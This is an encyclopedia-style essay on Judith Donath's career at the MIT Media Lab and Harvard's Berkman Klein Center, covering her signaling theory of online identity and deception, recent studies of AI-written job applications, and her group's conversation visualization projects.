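# Judith Donath: Career and Work from the MIT Media Lab to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center

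## Donath's career at MIT and Harvard

Judith Donath is an American writer, designer and artist who studies how people present themselves and judge one another through computers. She founded the Sociable Media Group at the MIT Media Lab and wrote *The Social Machine* (MIT Press, 2014), a book about designing online social spaces. She has been part of what is now Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society since at least 2007.

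People read Donath mainly because she took up certain questions early. *Update on Communities and Technologies 2007 Invited Speakers*, by Steinfield, Pentland and colleagues, announced her keynote for their conference. Her abstract ended with a question she thought was a growing worry online: "are you, in fact, a person?" The Berkman Klein Center's profile of her notes that a Wired article on disinformation from the end of 2019 mentioned her 1998 work on trolls in discussion groups. Jennifer Golbeck, reviewing *The Social Machine* in Science, expected it to become "the definitive text" for designers in the field. The quotation comes from Garamond Agency's *Judith Donath*, a page by Donath's literary agency, so its praise is to be expected.

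### Education and first jobs

Donath earned a bachelor's degree in history from Yale in 1983 and a master's from MIT in 1986. The title page of her doctoral thesis, *Inhabiting the virtual city* (1997), lists the master's as "Visual Studies", as does *Judith S. Donath*, an undated biography from about 1996. Later biographies, including one that Steinfield and colleagues circulated in 2007, put both of her MIT degrees in "Media Arts and Sciences". The title page is the better evidence because she submitted it to the university that had granted the degree, and the later wording looks like shorthand.

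Donath spent much of the roughly eight years between her master's and her first web projects in industry. According to the 1996 biography, she was a multimedia producer at Prodigy, an early American online service, from 1986 to 1990. She then worked as a design consultant in Tokyo in 1991 and as a visiting researcher at Interval Research in Palo Alto in 1993. She had also studied film at New York University, but she told McGonegal in *The Social Machine*, a 2014 alumni podcast about her book, that she had first come to MIT as a programmer.

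Donath wrote her doctoral thesis at the Media Lab, an interdisciplinary MIT research center that studied future forms of human communication. When the Lab was ten years old, MIT described it as supported by federal contracts and more than 150 corporations. Her supervisor was Andrew Lippman, the Lab's associate director, with whom she had worked since she first came to MIT. Lee Sproull, who studied the sociology of online groups, and William Mitchell, MIT's dean of architecture, read the thesis. Donath submitted it on 31 October 1996 and MIT awarded the degree in February 1997, so both years appear in accounts of her life.

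The thesis is about designing online places where people can see one another socially. Donath examined existing ones, including Usenet, a worldwide system of text discussion groups called newsgroups that was at its height in the 1980s and early 1990s, before web forums. Computers on the network copied each message to one another, so anyone who followed a newsgroup could read its messages and reply. Donath pointed out that Usenet's builders had planned it for trading technical information and that it had faults as a social place, since readers could not easily tell how many people were in a forum or who they were.

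### The web projects of 1994 and 1995

She thought the early web was even lonelier. In *The Electronic Postcard*, an entry in the catalog of a 1995 computer graphics conference, Donath (1995) complained that "each Web explorer wanders alone". The entry described her first remedy, a site she usually called the Electric Postcard. The sender picked a picture, wrote a message and typed in a friend's email address. The site kept the card and emailed the friend a web address and a claim number to use at a "Pickup Window". This extra step was necessary because nobody could yet read mail on the web.

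The postcard site went up at the end of December 1994. As Donath reported in *Inhabiting the virtual city*, people sent 10 to 20 cards a day in the first weeks and 1,000 to 2,000 a day the next summer. On some days around Christmas 1995 they sent more than 19,000, and the server could not keep up. The total was close to 1.7 million by late spring 1996. Donath had expected hypertext to attract people, because it let them put links, pictures and sounds in a message, but only about one card in 15 or 20 had any. She decided that people liked postcards because a postcard lets you keep in touch without having anything to say. This was a guess based on traffic figures and fan mail, but it fits the figures better than her first idea.

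Donath ran *Portraits in Cyberspace*, an art exhibition about identity online, and its judging on the web. Artists submitted over 300 works. The jurors were in Boston, Finland, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, with one more travelling from Croatia to Israel. Over ten days they scored each piece from 1 to 5, and they could see and dispute one another's scores. They nearly rejected one eventual prizewinner because its site was down when several of them tried to view it. The show opened on 10 October 1995 with about 80 works, and visitors could leave comments under them. A prizewinning piece made from drawings by gallery visitors at a kiosk prompted a complaint that the artist had let other people do the work and taken the credit.

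The Media Lab chose October 10, 1995, the tenth day of the tenth month, to celebrate its tenth birthday, and the exhibition opened that day as part of a larger online festival, *A Day in the Life of Cyberspace*. In the days before, the Lab invited contributions on subjects from privacy and faith to wealth and the environment, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on October 10th*. In an email sent two days beforehand, *10/10 -- A Day in the Life of Cyberspace* (Bits, 1995), the organizers also asked for the youngest and oldest users, families, people in war zones and astronauts in orbit.

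Two features of the festival site relate to Donath's later work. Visitors rated each other's comments, and the software favored comments with high ratings and new ones that few people had yet rated. Poorly rated comments became less prominent, but slowly enough that a couple of early low ratings could not hide one. Donath's impression, not based on measurement, was that the comments were lucid and well written compared with ordinary Usenet posts. The site also gave every participant a "capsule", a page that automatically collected whatever that person had posted or answered. Donath found this self-portrait made from behavior both promising and disturbing.

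Biographies of Donath often call these projects firsts. In 2007, Steinfield and colleagues credited her with "the first postcard service" and "the first interactive juried art show", and more cautiously with "an early large-scale web event". The MIT Media Lab's somewhat later biography, *Judith Donath*, has "the original postcard service", and Microsoft's *SCS ’06* carries the same text. By 2024 the festival HowTheLightGetsIn was omitting "juried" and crediting her with the first interactive art show of any kind, which can't be right because artists were showing interactive work decades before the web.

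These are all speaker biographies, which speakers commonly supply themselves, and none offers evidence. Donath's own records do establish that the postcard site was running by the end of 1994, when the public web was very new, and that it had many imitators within two years. She also gave the software away. In *Electric Postcard Office Operating Manual*, Donath (1998) asked anyone who ran a copy to credit the original. The postcard claim is therefore plausible, but confirming it would require a search for earlier services, and the biographies report no such search. Donath wrote in her thesis that a company called Art Technology Group had helped design the *A Day in the Life of Cyberspace* site and had built it.

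### The Sociable Media Group

Around 1996 Donath was a research scientist at the Media Lab. She then joined the faculty, and an undated MIT Media Lab biography has her as assistant professor and head of the Sociable Media Group. By June 2007 she was an associate professor. (The Lab's own database, in MIT Media Lab's *Judith S. Donath*, now calls her a "Former Research Scientist", which leaves out the professorships altogether.)

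KCRW's *Judith Donath*, the radio station's guest page for her, lists her as the group's founder, but none of these biographies gives a founding year. She probably founded it in the late 1990s, since the 1996 biography does not mention a group, while her biography as an assistant professor credits her with Chat Circles, a graphical chat program that she and her student Fernanda Viégas published in 1999.

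The group was named for its subject, sociable media. In an encyclopedia entry, *Sociable Media*, Donath (2004) defined these as media that "enhance communication and the formation of social ties among people", which includes handwritten letters. The group focused on computer-based media. Its members studied how people used existing systems and built new ones, many of which were visualizations of online conversations. The group was small, and its members had varied backgrounds. MIT Media Lab's *People*, from the group's later years, lists 21 alumni and four graduate students, including an electrical engineer and an artist with a degree in cinema and photography.

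Three of those alumni became well known. Viégas, who wrote her thesis on visualizing the archives of online groups, later led research on data visualization and AI at Google and became a professor of computer science at Harvard. danah boyd, who wrote at MIT about managing several identities online, became a leading researcher on teenagers and social media and founded the research institute Data & Society. Karrie Karahalios began auditing algorithms, which means testing from outside how automated systems treat people. She returned to the MIT Media Lab as a full professor in 2025, and MIT News lists a Sloan fellowship and a National Science Foundation career award among her honors. Donath published with all three, though it is hard to tell from the positions they have held how much they owe to her.

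### From MIT to Harvard

The Berkman Klein Center, called the Berkman Center until 2016, is a Harvard research center on the internet and society, now more than 25 years old. It works largely through a community of members, and the center's *BKC Welcomes 2025-26 New Community Members* (2025) groups newcomers into fellows, faculty associates and affiliates. Many people in its directory hold their main posts at other universities or in companies. A title at the center is therefore not equivalent to a Harvard professorship, and Donath's biographies do not list one. The center's interests and Donath's have grown closer. The stated theme in the center's *BKC Welcomes 2026-27 Fellows* (2026) is how AI is changing public institutions and human relationships.

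Donath moved gradually from MIT to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and for a while she held positions at both. In June 2007 she was directing her group at MIT. That September the center listed her among its "Fellows and Faculty" at an event, and in February 2008 it introduced her as both a Berkman fellow and director of the MIT group.

The sources don't establish what year Donath left MIT, but they suggest that she gave up the group in 2009 or not long after. She told McGonegal in 2014 that she had already left when she wrote *The Social Machine*. The Media Lab biography that calls her "formerly director" mentions a recent exhibition of the group's work at the MIT Museum, presumably the one she discussed on a Berkman podcast in February 2009. It also lists a book on the design of sociable media as unfinished, so it was written before the book appeared in 2014. Microsoft attaches the "formerly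 director" text to a 2006 talk, but she plainly still had the job then. SIGGRAPH's *Judith Donath* pairs a 2010 paper with an MIT affiliation, but that may simply be the last one the archive had on file.

Her Harvard titles have changed several times since.

| Date | Title | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | Fellow | Berkman Klein Center event listing |
| May 2014 | Fellow | Berkman Klein Center listing for her book launch |
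| 2014 | Faculty fellow | McGonegal |
| March 2020 | Fellows Advisory Board member | Berkman Klein Center news item |
| December 2022 to May 2023 | Faculty associate | Berkman Klein Center news items |
| Undated, 2016 or later | Advisor | MIT Media Lab biography |
| October 2026 | Faculty fellow | Berkman Klein Center profile |

Donath's current title appears to be "faculty fellow," though the Berkman Klein Center may not have updated her profile recently. Its *People* directory still listed her in early December 2026, but without a title.

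### The unfinished book

Donath has been working on a book about signals and honesty for nearly twenty years. Her 2007 biography mentions a book on how people signal identity, online and face to face. She also made a web page for a book in progress, *Signals, Truth & Design*, with chapters planned on deception, fashion, gifts and "The not-quite-human other". *The Social Machine*, a separate project, came out first. Her current manuscript, which she calls *The Cost of Honesty* on her site, is about technology, trust and deception. Its subject overlaps so much with the earlier plan that it may well be the same book, expanded and renamed.

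In a draft chapter, *Is Trust Obsolete?*, Donath (2021) distinguishes three ways to get the confidence we need before dealing with anyone. If you want to leave your house without worrying about burglars, you can fit a deadbolt, which makes burglary impossible (a constraint). You can install an alarm that calls the police, which makes it unprofitable (a sanction). Or you can live among neighbors who you believe wish you well, and only this is trust. Donath defines trust as a feeling, so she disagrees with the political scientist Russell Hardin, for whom I trust you when I think you have reason to keep our relationship going. Hardin's favorite example is a merchant in Dostoyevsky who profits for years from an officer's secret loans, then keeps the last one when the officer is transferred. Donath replies that a man who can do that so coldly was never in a relationship of trust.

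Her main claim in the chapter is that surveillance is replacing trust. As a teenager she hitchhiked only with friends and was often frightened. Now she gets into strangers' cars alone, because a ride-hailing company knows who the driver is and where the car is going. She sees some benefit in this change, since people more readily trust those like themselves, and trust does not extend easily from a village to a global network. She also concedes that there is no definitive evidence that people have become less trustworthy. She argues mostly from examples like the ride-hailing one, and she planned to follow the chapter with another on artificial agents that can display emotion without having any.

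That draft is dated 19 April 2021. In October 2026 the Berkman Klein Center still described her as writing the book, and neither its profile nor her own site gave a publisher or publication date.

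## Online identity and deception: theory and observation

### What Donath took from cities

Donath's thesis opens with a remark by the American urban writer William Whyte that what attracts people most is other people. Whyte complained that many planners built as if the opposite were true, and Donath thought the builders of online places were repeating the mistake. She warned that a badly designed online world might feel like a vast corporate plaza with a few benches, which people hurry through on their way home.

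Donath's central claim is that an online community needs an interface that conveys social cues. In her view, members must be able to see who is active and who associates with whom, and they need ways of expressing themselves that can change with the group's culture. When people meet in person, their bodies provide many of these cues. A raised eyebrow shows doubt, and people behave better when others can recognize them. Online, these cues are missing unless someone designs substitutes for them.

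She also drew on the urban planner Kevin Lynch, who studied what makes a city "legible", or easy to picture, by asking residents to draw maps of their cities. Donath concluded from his work that cities and charts are legible for different reasons. People remember a city's distinctive districts and odd details, so a perfectly regular layout may be the hardest to navigate. She therefore warned against virtual spaces that are geometrically striking but all look alike. She also criticized websites that drew a map of a town and put email in the post office, because the picture merely replaced a label.

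Donath admitted that the comparison with cities fails in one respect. An architect's building is only part of what people perceive, whereas an online designer also decides whether people can see who else is present. This gives designers more power over a community than architects have, and it is the best reason to take her claim seriously. The evidence for the claim is thinner, since she reasoned from studies of cities and from her own prototypes. She also conceded that some of the most successful online communities, such as the discussion service the WELL, were among the most technically primitive. People can evidently form a community with little help from the interface, partly because they find cues in plain text, as her study of Usenet showed.

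### Signaling theory

At the end of the thesis, Donath observed that anyone can claim a name, but claiming an entire history is hard because a long history is difficult to acquire. This is the basic idea of signaling theory, which she used in nearly everything she later wrote about deception.

Most of what we want to know about strangers is hidden. We can't see whether someone is honest or good at a job, so we rely on signals, which are visible things that tend to go with the hidden quality. But people who lack the quality often want to send the signal too. In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence studied this problem in job markets and the biologist Amotz Zahavi studied it in animals. Donath (2008), in *Signals in Social Supernets*, gave the resulting rule that a signal is reliable when the drawbacks of faking it outweigh the benefits to the faker.

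In *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, Donath used biologists' distinction between assessment signals and conventional signals. An assessment signal is hard to fake because producing it requires the quality it shows. A stag, for example, must be strong and healthy to carry big horns. Such a signal is good evidence only of the quality it requires, so an expensive car shows that its owner has money but not that the owner is attractive. A conventional signal has meaning only by custom. Anyone can wear a T-shirt that says "Powerlifter", and if enough weak people do, the shirt stops meaning anything. Most of an online profile is conventional, since a 62-year-old can just as easily enter 24 as their age.

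People still use conventional signals because sending and judging them takes little effort or risk. Donath's example from nature is a female frog that judges mates by their calls. The longer she listens, the more likely a snake is to eat her, so where there are many snakes she may settle for a shorter and less reliable call. Employers similarly skim résumés for fast-food jobs but check every claim for a senior post.

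A group can also keep a conventional signal honest by punishing liars, but someone has to catch them first, and checking has its own risks. If you test the man in the "Powerlifter" shirt by challenging him to a fight, you will lose if the shirt is honest.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a newcomer to a programming forum can win $500 of work by passing for an expert. Writing "expert" in a signature is free. Posting ten good answers to hard questions takes $200 worth of time for a real expert and $800 worth for a pretender, who has to look everything up.

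| Signal | Real expert's net gain | Pretender's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Expert" in the signature | $500 | $500 |
| Ten good answers | $300 | −$300 |

Readers learn nothing from the word "expert", since everyone has reason to write it. They can trust the answers because only real experts have reason to post them, though this depends on the stakes. If the work were worth $1,000, a pretender would clear $200 and start answering too.

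The forum could also make the word "expert" more trustworthy by exposing liars. Suppose a pretender who is exposed loses $1,000 in later work. Lying is then profitable only if members catch fewer than half of the liars, and honest experts pay nothing extra.

### The Usenet study

Donath wrote *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* as a chapter for the book *Communities in Cyberspace*. A draft was online by November 1996. She called her method ethnographic, meaning that she read conversations closely and interpreted them. Her examples come from newsgroups with very different manners, including rec.motorcycles, soc.couples.wedding, rec.pets.cats, misc.fitness.weights, comp.security.unix and alt.2600, a group about computer hacking.

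Donath examined each part of a Usenet message for clues about its writer, starting with the email address. The part after the @ sign affected a writer's standing much as a neighborhood does. A message about oceanography had more authority if it came from the Woods Hole research institute, while longtime Usenet users jeered at newcomers from America Online. Someone who used a free community account to offer "BIG $$$" for a programming job got a sarcastic reply. The address also hinted at what the writer had to lose, since a university could discipline or expel a student for abusing an account, but a commercial service could only cancel a subscription.

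Writing style was richer evidence of identity. Donath borrowed from the sociologist Erving Goffman the distinction between what people state about themselves and what they give off without quite meaning to. One of her examples is an aquarium enthusiast, given the pseudonym Owen Koslov, who said little about himself but answered several questions a day in an authoritative and rather pedantic voice. Regular readers would have had a good idea of how far to trust him. Style could also expose people. Newcomers to a cryptography mailing list were warned that they could recognize one notorious member by his favorite words, whatever address he used.

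The signature at the bottom of a message is easy to copy, so it is a conventional signal. People made it more useful by pointing to things a reader could check. In comp.security.unix, where a question about a security hole might come from someone planning a break-in, many members gave a job title and an office phone number. Programmers signed with jokes in computer code, which are hard to invent without knowing the language. Stealing someone else's joke risked a public accusation of plagiarism. Brides-to-be in the wedding group signed with their wedding dates, and other members would ask them if they were nervous yet.

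She described four kinds of deception, which overlap:

- **Trolling** is posing as a sincere member in order to start a fight. A user called Ultimatego told brides on small budgets that balloons were vulgar, and that anyone who couldn't afford a full formal wedding should go to city hall.
- **Category deception** is pretending to be a different kind of person, for example by lying about sex, age or expertise. Trolls do this as well. A user called keffo, who advised spraying hydrogen peroxide at cats to stop them clawing furniture, claimed to be a girl in eighth grade but was a male university student.
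- **Impersonation** is posing as a particular other person. Someone posted an anti-Semitic letter from an account that a new user had left logged in at a terminal.
- **Concealment** is hiding who you are. People did it to get around filters, but also to discuss depression or to avoid trouble with an employer.

Donath did not treat concealment as simply bad. She distinguished pseudonyms, which can acquire a reputation over time, from complete anonymity, which makes reputation impossible.

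The usual advice was to ignore trolls, if necessary with a killfile, a filter that hides everything a given person posts. Since ignoring someone is invisible, people announced it by posting "Plonk!", the sound of the offender landing in the file. Others wrote to the offender privately or complained to whoever ran the offender's system, which is how keffo lost his account. But one person who tried to reason with keffo by email got only obscene abuse, and groups wary of trolls sometimes attacked honest beginners.

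Two of her cases fit the theory especially well. The newsgroup alt.hackers was technically moderated but had no moderator to approve messages, so people could post only by hacking the system. Every message was therefore proof of some skill, and Donath saw far less boasting there than in alt.2600, where members kept demanding that braggarts prove something. The groups presumably differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The second case is the address line, which had been fairly reliable because the software filled it in and changing it took expertise. New programs then let users type any name they liked, which turned the address line from an assessment signal into a conventional one.

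Cases like these can show that a kind of deception happened, how readers spotted it and what they did next, but not how common it was. Donath acknowledged that nobody can count lies about age and the like, since many are not obvious. The collection is also skewed, because a successful lie never enters it. She was giving an informed impression when she wrote that gender deception seemed much less common in most newsgroups than in chat rooms, or that exaggerating one's status seemed "quite common". Even single cases could remain unresolved. When a self-described college junior asked rec.motorcycles whether a very powerful Kawasaki would make a good first bike, most readers decided that he was a troll, partly because he wrote from America Online and not from a university, but nobody ever found out.

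Classifying signals also takes judgment. When a bodybuilder in misc.fitness.weights posted a photograph and others challenged a rival to do the same, Donath counted the photograph as an assessment signal of muscles, although a person can post a photograph of somebody else. By 2008 she was more cautious, writing that very few signals are impossible to fake if people want to badly enough.

### Friends as witnesses

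The social networking sites of the early 2000s offered a new kind of evidence about strangers, a visible list of friends on each profile. In *Public displays of connection*, Donath and boyd (2004) looked at sites such as Friendster, Orkut and LinkedIn. They argued that the list makes a profile more believable, because it is harder to lie when people who know you have linked to your profile and can see what you wrote. They also expected people to behave better, since someone you treat badly on a date can complain to your friends.

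Donath and boyd wrote that this works only if the friends are real, know the person and would object to a lie, and they found problems with all three conditions. A determined liar can invent a circle of people who link to one another. On Friendster, linking to strangers was so common that users began to say "she's not my friend, she's my friendster". Friends also may not object to a false claim. A law professor on Orkut listed his career skills as "small appliance repair", which everyone who knew him took as a joke.

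Public lists of friends also reduce people's privacy. A San Francisco high school teacher had joined Friendster with friends whose profiles were full of risqué photographs when one of her students asked to be her friend on the site. Accepting would show the class her whole network, but refusing felt rude. Donath and boyd proposed letting users sort their contacts into groups and show each group different things.

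They predicted that friends would keep people honest, but they did not check any profiles against the facts. They compared networking sites with dating sites, where there had been many reports of lying. But the dating sites lacked friend lists and also used pseudonyms, so even a measured difference in honesty might have come from the networking sites' use of real names.

In *Signals in Social Supernets*, Donath asked whether social networking sites could let people maintain far more relationships than before, forming what she called a "supernet". The anthropologist Robin Dunbar had argued that new technology could not do this, because people need to meet face to face before they trust one another. Donath replied that it depends on how much effort or risk is involved in making a link. Orkut users could request a link with a click, so having a thousand friends meant little. A site called aSmallWorld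 could ban members who had a few requests declined, so they were careful whom they asked. Sconex, a site for high school students, checked that applicants attended their school by asking what color the third-floor lockers were.

But making links harder to form does not always reduce their number. Donath and boyd noticed that the biggest collectors on LinkedIn had far more connections than those on Friendster or Orkut, although LinkedIn made connecting harder. They presumed that a large business network was worth the trouble. Their explanation fits signaling theory, but it also shows how easily the theory can explain a result after the fact. Unless someone measures the benefits separately, almost any behavior can look worth the effort.

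Donath suggested, as a hypothesis to test, that some teenagers posted pictures of their drinking or drug use because doing so was risky. They would be showing that they had nothing to fear, or that they didn't want a future in which the pictures would matter. If so, warning them of the danger would only strengthen the signal, and making the behavior look foolish might work better. She also thought it was too early for clear evidence that the sites had changed society.

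Donath advised designers that making things easier can do harm. If a signal is believable because it takes effort, a tool that removes the effort also removes the reason to believe the signal.

### AI writing tools as a test

AI writing tools have since tested that warning in practice on a large scale. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a price. The applications ran from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that included the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and of the site's own one-click proposal writer in April 2023. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and estimated effort from the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application.

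Before ChatGPT, the proposals were consistent with signaling theory. Workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote one that fit the job better, and this held even across a single worker's own applications. Improving the fit by one standard deviation raised the chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to care about fit, because it predicted whether the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent less than a minute and a half on average, but that was enough to tell them apart.

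By the spring and summer of 2024, most of this had disappeared. Proposals from the site's AI tool scored more than twice the old average, and those that took more time tended to fit the job worse. A well-fitted proposal was worth only about $15 to an employer and no longer predicted that the job would be done well. The same would happen in the invented forum if a tool cut the pretender's $800 of work to almost nothing.

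Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site around the launch of its AI tool and found a similar drop: the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Honest effort therefore lost value too, much as a weightlifter's shirt no longer helps people recognize real weightlifters once everyone owns one.

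How much harm this does is less certain. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but nobody has observed such a shift on the site. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the five months after the launch, although these overall figures can stay the same even if less able workers replace more able ones.

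Evidence from outside Freelancer.com is mixed. In two field experiments with cover letters, *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that AI made the letters less informative. AI improved weak applicants' letters most, but these applicants got no more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) used a model to show that applicants' use of AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes.

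These studies support the general rule about signaling costs that Donath took from Spence and Zahavi, but they don't test her own claim that visible friends keep people honest. They also support her expectation that when one signal fails, people look for another that is harder to fake. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. Employers on Freelancer.com had already begun to rely more on workers' records on the site: Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's reputation score and a reply grew 22% stronger. A long history is still hard to acquire, as Donath wrote in 1996, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

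## Systems that make online conversation visible

A long posting history is good evidence about a stranger, but few people have time to read one. Between 1995 and about 2010, Donath and her students built programs that turned records of online activity into pictures, so people could understand a group or a person at a glance.

### Visual Who

One of the earliest programs grew out of the Unix command "who". In Joho the Blog's *Judith Donath on designing for sociality* (2014), a live paraphrase of her book launch, Donath recalls using the command during a summer in Japan to see which of her friends in Boston were online. *Visual Who* (Donath, 1995) presented a livelier alternative to the command's plain list, which she developed with help from Jon Orwant.

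Donath used two public files on the Media Lab's central computer. One listed the subscribers to every mailing list, from research groups to extreme skiing. The other recorded who was logged in and how long they had been idle.

The screen opens with about 700 names piled in the center. The user places a mailing list, such as the softball team's, anywhere on the screen as an anchor. The program connects each name to the anchor with an imaginary spring, which is stronger for people who resemble the list's typical subscriber. Those names move toward the anchor faster than the others.

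To set the strength of the springs, the program works out which other lists a list's subscribers favor. Donath's example is a cycling list with 20 members. If 15 of them also belong to a skiing list of 18, skiing counts for a lot in the cycling profile. If 15 belong to a moviegoers' list of 40, movies count for much less, since most people on that list aren't on the cycling list. The program then adds up the values of all the lists a person is on. If, for illustration, skiing had a value of 0.6 and movies 0.3, someone on both lists would score 0.9 for cycling without subscribing to the cycling list.

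A name comes to rest at the average of the anchors' positions, weighted by the strength of its springs. With two anchors and springs of strength 3 and 1, it stops a quarter of the way from the anchor with the stronger spring to the other. Four anchors, one in each corner, can make a name's position ambiguous, because a name pulled equally by either pair of opposite anchors lands in the middle. The user can tell such names apart by dragging one anchor and watching which name follows.

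Color shows membership in lists the user picks, such as faculty or students, and brightness shows how strongly all the anchors together pull on a name. When Donath's team added the skateboarders' list, one professor's name moved from the faculty cluster to the students. They thought this was a bug until they realized that he taught music and worked on many projects with the skateboarders, most of whom were musicians. Donath presented this as the kind of insight she wanted, but a viewer who knew less about the Lab might have concluded that he skateboarded.

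In a second mode, Visual Who showed only people who were logged in, and their names darkened as they sat idle. The screen showed very few names at four in the morning and well over a hundred at one in the afternoon. Visual Who thus restored people's ability to see who is around and who tends to associate with whom, as people in a building do without trying.

Donath reported no user study, and she thought the screen could legibly hold about 700 names at most. *Visual Who* describes LaserWho, an exhibit version of the program that Donath, Spiegel and colleagues made with Joseph Paradiso's group at the Lab. Visitors moved the anchors with hand gestures in front of a large screen, and music changed with the picture. The team showed LaserWho at a festival in Venice in 1999 and at the SIGGRAPH computer graphics conference in 2000, where it displayed the names of people who had published at SIGGRAPH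 over 25 years. The group also exhibited its work at the MIT Museum.

### Chat Circles

Viégas and Donath's *Chat Circles* (1999) represented people in a chat room as plain circles. In ordinary chat rooms, a session with 20 people looked almost the same as one with two. Anyone who stopped typing vanished from view, so people felt they had to keep posting. Some programs solved this with cartoon figures, but the figures had only a few broad expressions, so everything a user typed came with one of them.

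Each person is a colored circle with a name beside it, and your own has a white outline. When you post a message, your circle brightens and grows to hold the words. After a few seconds the words fade and the circle shrinks back to a dot. The dot grows fainter while you stay silent but remains on the screen as long as you are connected, so others can still see people who read without posting.

You can read messages only from circles near yours, within what Viégas and Donath called your "hearing range". More distant circles appear as hollow outlines that still grow and shrink as their owners type. You can see that people across the screen are having a lively argument, but you have to move your circle closer to read it. You can also move away from someone boring, and everyone can see you leave.

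A separate history screen has a vertical timeline for each person, in that person's color. Each message is a horizontal bar across its author's timeline, solid if it was within your hearing range and hollow otherwise. Pointing at a bar shows its text. The number of bars on a timeline shows whether that person dominated the conversation or mostly read in silence.

Viégas and Donath reported only informal testing of an early version with "several students." The students had no trouble telling one another apart by color, and the history helped them catch up on what they had missed. Some could not see how the moving circles related to the lines in the history. These tests show that people could use the program, but not that they had better conversations.

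Chat Circles also worked best when it was busy. A lone visitor saw an empty black screen and had nothing to do, so a later version added background pictures for people to explore and talk about. Another version, Talking in Circles, applied the hearing range to voices, so two people on a conference call could move aside to talk privately.

### Loom and Loom2

Usenet posed a different problem because its conversations lasted for weeks and readers saw them as lists of subject lines. MIT Media Lab's *Loom* describes a program by Karrie Karahalios, whom Donath advised, that drew a newsgroup as a kind of woven cloth.

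Each row represents a person, and time runs from left to right. Every message is a mark on its author's row, and lines join the messages in a thread, so a conversation zigzags between rows. Colors can stand for subjects or for the endings of email addresses, such as .com and .edu. In another mode, replies are red and messages that start a thread are white. The user can sort the most frequent posters to the top and zoom in far enough to read a single message.

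The program's images varied from group to group. In a group about Java programming, most threads were short, typically a question and an answer. In soc.culture.greek, threads moved quickly among many people, while one person appeared to post many messages outside any thread. A newcomer could use the images to tell whether a group was mainly for getting help or for debate. Karahalios illustrated the program with these groups but reported no test with users.

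In Loom2, the successor to Loom, the group tried to convey a newsgroup's mood as well as its activity. The MIT Media Lab's *Loom2* lists four planned views, from a landscape of many groups down to a single person over time. *Developing Legible Visualizations for Online Social Spaces* (boyd, Lee and colleagues, 2002) presented a series of design experiments but no finished system.

For one experiment, boyd and colleagues used real messages and drew each conversation as a ring of people, with more frequent posters shown larger. They compared two newsgroups with similar names. The support group soc.support.transgendered had large rings in which many people posted several times, while alt.transgendered was overrun with advertisements and almost every message stood alone. The contrast is striking, but the two groups were very different, and boyd and colleagues admitted that it was hard to notice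 any but the most extreme differences.

The designers had more trouble showing mood. One sketch showed a person as a smooth shape that became jagged as their messages turned hostile. But hostility is welcome in some newsgroups, such as alt.flame, so the jagged shape might make someone the group enjoyed look bad. Drawing frequent posters larger could make the most annoying member look like the most valuable. The designers also assumed that software could identify the tone of each message, which it could not do well in 2002.

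### Data portraits

A data portrait is a picture of a person made from records of what they have said or done. In *PeopleGarden* (1999), Xiong and Donath proposed data portraits for message boards and drew each member as a flower.

Each petal is one message, and the petals run clockwise from oldest to newest. They fade with age, so a pale flower belongs to someone who has stopped posting. People who started posting earlier have taller stems. Small circles on a petal show the number of replies to that message, and the petal can be magenta if the message started a conversation or blue if it was a reply. The flowers form a garden that represents the whole board.

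Xiong and Donath drew a garden for a board with about 1,200 messages by 150 authors over two months. Most of the fullest flowers were also among the tallest, but one relative newcomer had a short stem and a huge bloom. They compared two boards with about 200 messages each, one with a single enormous flower among small ones and the other with flowers much more equal in size. On a smaller board, they could see from the circles that newcomers had about an even chance of getting a reply.

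They had done no formal user testing. In informal feedback, most people found it easy to tell from a flower's height how long someone had been on the board, but using more than two petal colors made the picture too cluttered.

Members of Donath's group later made portraits from other kinds of records, which Donath, Dragulescu and colleagues, in *Data portraits* (2010), discussed together.

| Portrait | Made by Donath with | Records | What the viewer sees |
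|---|---|---|---|
| Themail | Fernanda Viégas and Scott Golder | Email between two people | Monthly columns of words the two use unusually often with each other |
| Lexigraphs | Alex Dragulescu | Twitter posts | Identical head shapes outlined in each user's typical words, moving to the rhythm of their posts |
| Personas | Aaron Zinman | Web pages that mention a name | The person sorted into categories of roles and interests |
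| Mycrocosm | Yannick Assogba | Facts people record about themselves, such as what they ate for breakfast | Simple graphs |

Themail and Lexigraphs select words that differ from the norm, much as a caricaturist selects unusual features. Themail compares the words two people exchange with the rest of the owner's email and with ordinary English, so it drops a word like "the" but would keep the name of a shared project.

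Donath and her students designed Themail for private reflection, but users liked to show its pictures to others, as they might a photograph of themselves with a friend. In her thesis *Revealing individual and collective pasts*, which Donath supervised, Viégas evaluated visual histories of a chat room, a wiki, Usenet groups and email. She found that they could help people form impressions faster, reflect on themselves and tell stories about the past.

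### Misleading and exposing people

Donath and colleagues raised this problem themselves. PeopleGarden shows a bully who posts every day as a beautiful flower. A portrait in the form of a business chart looks authoritative even if the designer chose the statistics badly. People also read sex and mood into anything that resembles a face, so the heads in Lexigraphs have no features. Personas sometimes merged different people with the same name, and its makers meant it as a warning about letting computers characterize people.

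Donath and her colleagues called these pictures portraits because viewers expect a portrait to be one artist's interpretation. This works less well on a message board than in a gallery, because they also wanted the portraits to represent members and affect how others treated them. Someone who glances at a stranger's flower portrait before deciding whether to reply probably won't consider the artist's point of view. Members could also manipulate their portraits, since posting takes little effort and more posts produced a fuller flower.

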